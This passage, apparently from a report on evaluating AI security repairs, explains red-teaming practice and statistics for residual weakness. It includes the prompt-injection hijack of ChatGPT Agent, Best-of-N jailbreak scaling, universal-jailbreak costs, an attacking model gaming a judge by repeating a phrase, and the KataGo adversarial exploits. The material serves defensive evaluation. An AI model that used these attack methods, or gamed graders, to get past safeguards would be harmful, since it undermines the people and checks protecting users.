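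The testers' budget should depend on what an exploit is worth to an attacker. If a thief could collect 20 refunds before the shop noticed, a new exploit would be worth $8,000, and $600 of testing would be far too little. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. Testers should also record the hours, attempts and money spent on each successful attack, so that an evaluator can judge whether attacks are too expensive to be worthwhile.

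Developers know best where a repair might be weak, but they also have the most to lose from finding out. Carlini and colleagues warn that after months of work on a defence, its developers can easily assume it works, and they have to switch to trying as hard as they can to show that it doesn't. Outsiders are less attached to the defence and sometimes have different skills. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how testers from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined them with a prompt-injection attack, they could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

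An outside tester may still depend on the developer, which may pay the tester, choose what the tester sees, and decide what to publish. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI wrote this account of their work. The result deserves more confidence if the testers' pay doesn't depend on it and they can publish their findings themselves.

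Finally, someone has to judge which attacks succeeded. A judge model can grade thousands of answers, but an attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the system. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to get a high score just by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the human competition, a program decided the results but sometimes got them wrong, so people ruled on appeals.

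The way testers combine several attacks also affects the result. Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on task $i$ and 0 if it fails, with $N$ tasks in all. The success rate of the best single attack is

$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{a,i}$$

But an attacker can choose a different attack for each task, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a s_{a,i}$$

Suppose the shop's tester tries ten kinds of order. Forged receipts get money on four of them, and false stories get money on four others. The best single attack succeeds 40% of the time, but a thief who knows both can get money on 80% of the orders. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting every order on which at least one attack succeeds, which gives the 80% figure.

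### Whether full access makes the test unfair

A developer may object that testers with special access find weaknesses that no real attacker would. OpenAI makes a version of this point about UK AISI's tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, switch off individual safeguards and use model versions with some safeguards removed. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards and let the testers attack them again. UK AISI has since run further rounds of tests on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

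According to OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques by the end of the 2025 tests, and the attempts set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. A fully informed tester's success rate therefore probably overstates what criminals will achieve. For example, if an attack takes 500 flagged messages to develop and the company bans people after 20, most attackers will never finish it.

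Some attackers will get around limits on their access by opening new accounts, practising on a similar model whose weights are public, or buying a finished attack that needs only one message. The MELON results also suggest that not knowing about a defence may not hold attackers back much. Testers usually have weeks, while real attackers may have years, so giving testers extra access partly makes up for the shorter time.

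Testers with full access are more likely than those with ordinary accounts to find any weakness in the repair, and they will find it sooner. They can then try to repeat each successful attack from an ordinary account, with bans and monitoring switched on, and record how much time and money it takes. If an attack works only with full access, the developer can reasonably treat it as less urgent, but it is still evidence that the repair is incomplete.

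Testers should also use only attacks that the developer claims to resist. If the shop claims that no chat message can produce a false refund, a tester who bribes an employee hasn't disproved the claim. Carlini and colleagues consider such findings useful but don't count them as breaking the defence.

### Signs of a bad test

An evaluator who has only the developer's test report can still spot many bad tests. The most common sign is that every attack predates the repair. The developer may have trained the system on those attacks, in which case the test measures little more than memorisation. Weak attackers are harder to recognise, because "we used adaptive attacks" can describe anything from a month of expert work to an old program run with its standard settings. A report that doesn't give the attackers' access, hours and number of attempts probably can't support its conclusion.

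Sometimes the numbers themselves show that an attack wasn't working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several such signs for image classifiers:

- An attack that improves an image over many steps does worse than one that takes a single step.
- An attacker with full access does worse than one without it.
- Random changes fool the classifier when a deliberate attack does not.
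- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit, which should defeat any classifier.

The second sign also applies to chatbots. If testers who have read the filter's rules find fewer exploits than testers who haven't, the informed testers probably didn't make proper use of what they knew.

SABRE, a defence for image and speech classifiers, had several of these faults and was still published at one of the top computer security conferences. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that SABRE was 84% accurate on one set of speech recordings normally and 96% under attack. Its developers had not tried an adaptive attack. They had also made SABRE look better by comparing it with a faulty version of adversarial training. The faulty version failed against more than 70% of attacks on handwritten digits, while a correct version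 fails against about 11%.

Carlini found a mistake in the evaluation code. After he corrected one line, SABRE's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The developers released a second version with a component that their paper hadn't mentioned, then a third and a fourth. A one-line change broke each of them. The developers said at one point that their original experiments had included the extra component and at another that they hadn't, so it was no longer clear which system their published results described.

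A company can make the same mistake by testing a prototype and releasing something else. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's products from end to end, it found settings that let harmful material in or out without any check by the moderation system. The test report should identify the exact version the testers attacked, and someone should compare that version with the one customers will use.

It's also worth checking whether the developer counted successful attacks the same way before and after the repair. Suppose that in 100 attacks on the shop's old chatbot, it promised a refund 40 times and paid one 25 times. In 100 attacks on the repaired chatbot, it promises a refund 38 times and pays one 20 times. If the shop counts promises before the repair and payments after it, the attack success rate appears to fall by half, from 40% to 20%. If the shop uses the same measure both times, the rate falls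 from 40% to 38% for promises, or from 25% to 20% for payments.

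## Putting numbers on the remaining weakness

Testing a repaired system produces counts, such as 300 attempts and no successes. Evaluators can use these counts to estimate how often the system would fail, how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, and how much it would cost to find one. Each estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold against a determined attacker.

### No successes in 300 attempts

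Suppose the furniture shop's tester writes 300 new versions of the staff story, and none of them gets money from the repaired chatbot. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If more than 1% of such messages worked, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing all 300 fail. Statisticians call this 1% a 95% *upper confidence bound*. When no attempt succeeds, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. If 3 of the 300 messages had worked, the measured rate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.6%.

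The bound covers only messages like the ones the tester wrote, so it doesn't limit how often a forged receipt would work. Even for the staff story, counting 300 tests may overstate the evidence. Suppose the tester made up ten stories and worded each in thirty ways. If the filter treats all wordings of a story alike, the tester has effectively run only ten tests, and ten failed attacks give an upper bound of about 26%.

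The judge's mistakes also affect the bound. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, compared its automatic judges with human labels on 600 responses and found that the judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If the shop's judge missed the same share, 300 attacks recorded as failures would support a bound of about 1.3% instead of 1%.

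Small counts make it hard to tell whether a repair helped. If 5 of 100 attacks worked before the repair and 2 of 100 worked after it, the measured success rate fell by more than half. But with only seven successes in total, a repair that did nothing would give a result at least this good more than 20% of the time.

### When the attacker keeps trying

A filter that misses 1% of attacks sounds strong. But if an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

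$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance can be much lower or much higher. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, a thief who sends one message 100 times has really made one attempt, with a 1% chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of different responses by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 shows that the system isn't just repeating itself, although the attempts may still resemble one another.

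A thief who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the thief has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The shop can reduce the thief's chances by banning accounts that send too many suspicious messages.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) made repeated attempts a standard form of attack on language models. The method makes small random changes to a harmful request, over and over, until one version works. The changes that succeeded showed no significant relationship to the content of the request, which suggests that the attacker benefited from the number of attempts rather than from finding an especially effective way to disguise the request.

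Later researchers tried to forecast how well such an attack would do with more tries. Measuring each request's success rate in a short test and putting it into the formula for independent attempts can make the forecast too low. A request that gets through once in 500 tries on average has about an 82% chance of never getting through in a test of 100 tries. The formula would then predict that it never gets through, even though it has about an 86% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 tries.

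Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these rare successes by assuming that the requests' chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Write $S_n$ for the share of requests that get a harmful answer within $n$ tries. Their forecast for a larger number of tries, $N$, is

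$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

When more requests have a tiny chance of success, $\alpha$ is smaller and the attack progresses more slowly. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 harmful requests. These are their results for GPT-4.1-mini, using one of their two judges:

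| Attack | Succeeded within 1,000 tries | Simple forecast from 100 tries | Beta forecast from 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random changes to the text | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| A model trained to add text to the request (ADV-LLM) | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| A model trained to rewrite the request (Jailbreak-R1) | nearly 100% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The simple forecast was wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and theirs by 1.7, across all the combinations of attack, model and judge they tried. They could also estimate how many tries an attack needs. They predicted that random changes would need 466 tries to succeed on 95% of requests against a small Llama model, and the actual number was 484.

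With one try per request, ADV-LLM worked better than random changes against GPT-4.1-mini, but by 15 tries it worked worse. A developer who tested a repair with only single attempts would have mistaken ADV-LLM for the more serious threat.

The models in this experiment are old, and each try was unaffected by earlier failures. The shape of the curve is also in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law in the number of tries, and that an apparent speed-up at large numbers of tries could come from the limited size of the test sets. Feng and colleagues' method looks reasonable for predicting the effect of a tenfold increase in tries, which they tested, but there is much less reason to trust it for a thousandfold increase.

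More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. In a random check of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, Timm and colleagues' judges wrongly counted two as jailbreaks. At that rate, if a model correctly refused the same request 100 times, the judges would still record at least one success about 87% of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a case in which researchers repeatedly asked a model the same harmful questions without disguising them. The success rate was 100% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% by their own informal reading.

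### Weaknesses that nobody has found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. An evaluator with two red teams can use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed.

Suppose two teams test the shop's chatbot separately. The Leeds team finds 12 weaknesses and the York team finds 10, with 6 on both lists. York found 6 of Leeds's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 findings are half of the total, there are about 20 weaknesses:

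$$\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together the teams know of $12+10-6=16$ weaknesses, which leaves about four of the estimated 20 unknown. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had shared only four findings, the estimate would have been 30 weaknesses, with 12 still unknown. With eight shared, it would have been 15, with one unknown.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a weakness the first team found than one it missed. That assumption fails if both teams use the same methods. Suppose the chatbot actually has 40 weaknesses, but both teams rely on a public toolkit that can expose only 20 of them. The teams might still find 12 and 10 weaknesses, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. That would be about right for the weaknesses the toolkit can expose, but it would leave out the other 20.

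Something similar happened in FAR.AI's tests. Timm and colleagues had a program combine known jailbreak techniques at random, and had an experienced red-teamer choose combinations by hand from the same collection. The expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two vulnerable models. But the expert's attacks worked best on the same models and subjects as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert's attacks exploited the same weak points more effectively. If two searches favor the same weak points, a large overlap between their findings would be poor evidence that few other weaknesses exist.

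The estimate can also be too high. If Leeds tests only refunds and York tests only delivery questions, their findings may not overlap, and the formula will divide by zero. The evaluator should give both teams the same task but encourage them to use different tools, and keep their findings separate until both have finished.

*Good-Turing estimation*, which comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, needs only one list. Suppose testers report 40 successful attacks on the chatbot, and the evaluator sorts them into exploit families. Ten families contain only one attack each. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will belong to a new family is

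$$\frac{10}{40}=25\%$$

The estimate is a quarter because ten of the 40 attacks were each the only example of their family. Any one of those ten would have been new to someone who had seen the other 39. If every family had turned up several times, the estimate would be zero, and more testing of the same kind would probably find little that was new.

The 25% is not the share of families that remain unknown, because the testers might have missed one common family or hundreds of rare ones. The estimate also depends on how the evaluator sorts the attacks. If the evaluator assigns eight of the ten single attacks to families already on the list, only two remain and the estimate drops to 5%.

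*STADS* (2018) applies Good-Turing to *fuzzing*, which tests software by automatically feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the method is useful even when the tests find no error, because a first error would be a new kind of behaviour. Suppose the shop's tester sorts 1,000 conversations by what the chatbot did. None ended in a false refund, and four kinds of behaviour occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of behaviour is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, so the chance of a false refund should be no higher than that.

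According to *STADS*, most such methods assume that the chance of finding each kind of behaviour stays about the same throughout the test. Adaptive attackers change it on purpose. An automated attacker might find one working exploit and produce 60 more like it. The chatbot would then have 100 successful attacks on record but still only ten families with a single attack each, so the estimate would fall from 25% to 10% although nobody had looked anywhere new. A human attacker who is bored with the known families, or knows that the shop has repaired them, will look elsewhere and find new ones more often than the estimate predicts.

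Capture-recapture becomes unreliable for similar reasons. A team that reads the other's report may look for variations on the same weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large, or avoid them, which makes it too small. The number of weaknesses doesn't stay fixed either. The shop's repairs to the 16 known ones may create others, and an attacker who knows of the repairs will test the repaired parts first. Both estimates are therefore most useful for deciding whether to continue a particular kind of test. They can show that a search was incomplete, but a low estimate can't show that a new attacker will find nothing.

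### What a new exploit costs

A thief who could gain $8,000 in fraudulent refunds has reason to spend $600 finding a new exploit, but not $50,000. An evaluator can measure how much money, computing or expert time it takes to find one.

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses money. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5 and cybersecurity, their work gives three different costs:

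| Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $24 | Spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found |
| $206 | Expected cost of finding and confirming one, for an attacker who drops weak candidates after eight requests |
| $954 | The same, for an attacker who tests every candidate on about a hundred requests |

The two higher figures also account for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten unrelated tricks. A headline could give any of the three figures as the cost of breaking Grok. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that worked in at least one of the five areas, and the random search found none for biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, however, describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested.

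The testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the "3 divided by attempts" rule to put a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost of finding one. Grok 4.5 has the same limit in biology. The limit therefore depends more on how much the testers searched than on how strong any particular model is. It also applies only to their kind of search, which left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and UK AISI had already found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 by other means.

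Prices change, so Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the computing operations that an attack uses. They point out that if one model gives in at the first attempt and another at the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten tries, although the second takes ten times as much effort. One of their comparisons is between a small Qwen model and a version of it with extra safety training:

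| Attack | Success within ten tries, before and after | Computing needed to reach 50% success, before and after (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86%, 83% | 21.2, 24.5 |
| A second model that rewrites the request (PAIR) | 98%, 75% | 31.3, 44.8 |
| Search using the model's gradients (GCG) | 36%, 67% | not reached, 189.0 |

An attacker can use the templates, which needed the least computing before the training and still do. The training increased the computing they need by only about 16%, but a developer who tested only with PAIR would report a 43% increase. The training also made the gradient search more successful. An evaluator should therefore look at whichever attack needs the least computing on each version, even if it is a different attack each time.

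The amount of computing an attack uses doesn't measure the human skill it requires, which attackers often lack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records how long its own experts needed to attack two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The successful attacks worked about equally well on both.

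This is some of the best evidence that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find, but it covers only two models and one subject that companies defend especially well. The expert also broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the later model. Part of the 40-fold difference is therefore due to whether someone had published a usable attack. If someone published the attack that took seven hours to find, the next attacker might need only minutes.

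In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at AISI, Xander Davies calls the time needed to jailbreak a model "a pretty rough metric". His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards, since in its data a model's general ability had almost no relationship to its resistance to attack. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

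Newer figures are scarce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges also took hours. Neither figure can extend the trend, because the 40-fold comparison was about biology, but both show that experts could still break leading models in less than a working day in 2026. If such an expert charges $150 an hour, seven hours cost $1,050, which would deter a bored teenager but not a criminal who expects to earn $8,000. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

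To predict what happens if the developer and the attacker both keep going, an evaluator needs to know more than the cost of one exploit. The evaluator can divide the computing an attacker needs to beat a repair by the computing the developer used to make it. If that ratio stays at 0.1, the attacker needs $100,000 to overcome each $1 million the developer spends on retraining, so the developer will probably run out of money first. The ratio was about 0.08 in the Go experiment in which researchers retrained an attacking program against the repaired KataGo.

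The ratio of attack cost to repair cost is a poor guide to whether a particular attacker will try. An exploit that costs $100,000 is too expensive for someone stealing refunds, even if the developer spent $1 million on the repair. If a filter cost $100 to install and $200 to defeat, the ratio of 2 would favour the developer, but $200 would stop hardly anyone. Comparing the two budgets also leaves out part of the cost on both sides, because one repair can protect every user and attackers can share one exploit.

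### Choosing a number

The right measure depends on what somebody has to decide:

| Question | Measure | What the evaluator has to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this kind of attack still work? | Attack success rate and its upper bound | How many attempts were truly different, and who judged them |
| Will somebody who keeps trying get through? | Share of requests that succeed within $N$ tries | $N$, and whether the attacker could learn from failures |
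| How many weaknesses did two teams miss? | Capture-recapture estimate | Which methods the teams shared |
| Is more testing of the same kind worthwhile? | Good-Turing estimate | How the evaluator sorted the attacks into families |
| Would a likely attacker bother? | Cost of a new exploit | The attacker's skill, tools and access |
| Can the developer afford to keep repairing the system? | Ratio of attacker's to developer's computing | What each side's total includes |

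A success rate alone doesn't show how hard a system is to attack. Suppose two developers both report 1%. One sent 1,000 old jailbreaks to its chatbot, once each, and ten worked. An attacker with a few hundred more like them would probably get something. The other developer hired experts, told them how the repair worked and gave them 800 tries at each of 1,000 harmful requests, and they succeeded on ten requests. The second chatbot is far harder to attack. Readers likewise can't compare Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for Fable 5's new filter with another company's unless they know who attacked the filter and how many tries the attackers had.

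## The repairs of Go programs

An evaluator who has estimated how much weakness remains can compare the estimate with what happened after earlier repairs. The fullest public record of such repairs is for the Go program KataGo. Between 2022 and 2024, a group of researchers repeatedly attacked the program, and its developer repaired it between attacks. The researchers recorded the games and the computing used each time. Every game has a clear winner, so nobody had to judge which attacks succeeded.

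### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a *group*. If the opponent occupies every empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board. A player can pass instead of placing a stone. When both players pass in a row, the game ends, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

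Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself. During a game, KataGo also searches ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the best KataGo version of 2022 played about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players when it used no search, and much better than any human when it used 4,096 visits. By the end of 2023, KataGo needed only about 64 visits to surpass the best humans, according to Tseng and colleagues. A win rate against KataGo therefore means little without the number of visits.

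### The pass exploit

Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program in games against fixed copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no direct access to the network's weights (this is called grey-box access). The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or one with more search.

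The first successful attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search.

The attacker secures one corner and leaves a few stones scattered around the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. But the games used computer Go rules under which a stone stays on the board unless the opponent captures it, and empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player. KataGo passes without capturing the scattered stones, the attacker passes too, and KataGo gets no points for most of what it surrounded. KataGo had trained under these rules, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the loss.

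The researchers repaired this with a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own territory, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The patch counts an area as KataGo's territory only if the opponent couldn't take it even if KataGo passed for the rest of the game. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

The patch weakened KataGo's normal play little, if at all. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong, but if the games were independent, equally strong versions would rarely get results this lopsided, so the patched one may be slightly weaker.

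This exploit was easy to repair because it depends on a single action, passing, and an ordinary program can check whether a pass is safe. The patch works wherever the attacker puts its stones and however many there are, so it stops the whole exploit family. But it doesn't fix weaknesses that don't involve passing, and when Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched KataGo, that attacker found a much worse weakness.

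### The cyclic exploit

The new attacker makes a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which an amateur would do virtually every time. It usually plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

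This attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits, so the patch hadn't created the weakness. KataGo's results improved slowly with more search. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

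Like the first attacker, this one loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats humans, and humans beat it, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that such loops become rarer in real games as players get stronger. If that were reliably true, KataGo's results against strong opponents would have been good evidence of its worst-case performance.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the exploit by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people then used the exploit against several more programs. Finding the exploit took thousands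 of GPU-days, but a strong player could learn it from a few game records.

A rule like the pass patch wouldn't work here. KataGo makes its mistake over many moves, any one of which might be reasonable in another position, and a ring can have many shapes and sizes. A programmer would have to write a rule that identified which rings were in danger and specified how to respond, which is a large part of playing Go well.

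### KataGo's retraining

David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried adversarial training. From December 2022, about 0.1% of the games KataGo played against itself began from hand-written positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in ordinary games. It later grew to a few tenths of a percent as he added positions with other dangerous rings of stones that online players had found.

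By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games with search set to 32 visits, but 50 games are too few to rule out a win rate of up to about 6%. *Early adversarial training*, the researchers' page on this repair, reports that with no search, the attacker still won about 6% of 2,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but now in the middle of one side of the board rather than in the corner.

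The retraining did seem to affect the right part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations differed mainly in a few places in one layer, and retraining had changed the activations there in a similar way. So KataGo had probably learned something about rings, though not enough to judge all of them correctly.

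Tseng and colleagues continued the contest. Their paper's versions differ in some figures, and those given here follow the latest, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, and its appendices. The table shows the main attacks on KataGo's official versions:

| KataGo version | Attacker | Attacker's wins | With more search | Attacker's computing as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
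| May 2023 | Original cyclic, trained further | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | Drops sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

Each share includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. Wang and colleagues had estimated the 10% share at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues raised the estimate of KataGo's computing, which lowered the share.

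The *gift* attack exploited a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which saves a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so training on rings probably did not cause this mistake. The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 version, probably because it had specialised in luring the December 2023 version into such positions.

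In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the new cyclic attacker to the training. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 for 293 more GPU-days, or about a month on ten GPUs. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. The 92% win rate mentioned earlier comes from the paper's introduction, which doesn't give the amount of search KataGo was using.

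The large-ring attack was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version with the earlier cyclic method, even at 512 visits. With the large-ring method, Pelrine beat the same version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo was limited to a single visit.

Tseng and colleagues say that the defences they studied made attacks harder. The evidence for KataGo's own retraining is mixed. The repaired versions lost less often than the 2022 version and benefited more from extra search. But the additional training that the cyclic attackers needed did not increase from one repair to the next. It was 1,155 GPU-days against the May 2023 version, 1,098 against the December 2023 version and 293 against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attacker trained against the December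 2023 version learned slowly partly because of how they had set up its training and partly through bad luck, so the falling figures aren't good evidence that KataGo was becoming easier to attack either.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu, KataGo's developer, had devoted less than 1% of its training games to the exploit, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more serious effort would do better. They repaired the 2022 version in nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. During the repairs, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep up its general strength.

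KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, so the repairs avoided cycling. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the large store of past games used in training, which unintentionally still included every earlier round.

To test the final version, they trained the ninth attacker for longer than most of the others. They also trained two attackers that had not taken part in the earlier rounds:

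| Attacker | What it started from | Attacker's wins | With more search | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | The eighth attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| "Atari" | An early attacker that did not yet use rings | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| "Stall" | The original cyclic attacker | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

The "atari" attacker is named for leaving many of its stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It had the best chance of finding something new because it started from a program that didn't use the cyclic exploit, but it still found another version of that exploit.

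These results are better than those of the unrepaired KataGo, which the original attacker beat 97% of the time at 4,096 visits. The two outside attackers had almost stopped winning at that setting. But the ninth attacker shows that the weakness was still there. It also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the official December 2023 version, which it had never trained against, so two separately repaired programs still shared a weakness.

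The earlier rounds also show that a weak attacker can easily make a repair look good. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the versions they trained against whenever KataGo used at least 16 visits, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier attackers had become stuck on poor strategies. Someone who stopped after the eighth round might have concluded that KataGo was becoming safe.

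The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version won 66% of its games against the version repaired nine times. The repaired program was still far better than any human, but a professional using KataGo to analyse ordinary games might prefer the unrepaired version.

### Changing the network

KataGo's weakness may have come from its design. It uses a *convolutional* network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A *vision transformer* can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around one and trained it from scratch, only on its own games, for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it matches the best humans at 32,768 visits and surpasses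 them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic attacker had not trained against this program, but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting without computer help, and found it the easiest of the programs to beat. Since both kinds of network lost to cyclic attacks, convolution can't fully explain the weakness.

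The attacker's training for this attack took 467% as much computing as the transformer's training, including the original attacker's training, and the additional training alone took 73%. These percentages are high partly because the transformer's training was so short, and nobody had retrained it on rings.

Tseng and colleagues think that training by self-play is a likely cause. When a program plays only copies of itself, its misjudgements may never be exploited, because its opponent makes them too. They didn't test this directly, and other work gives some reason to doubt that self-play is the only cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a small convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. By their measure, the cyclic attack had about a 70% chance of succeeding against it. However, human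 games probably contain few such rings, so the network may have had as little chance to learn about them as a program trained by self-play.

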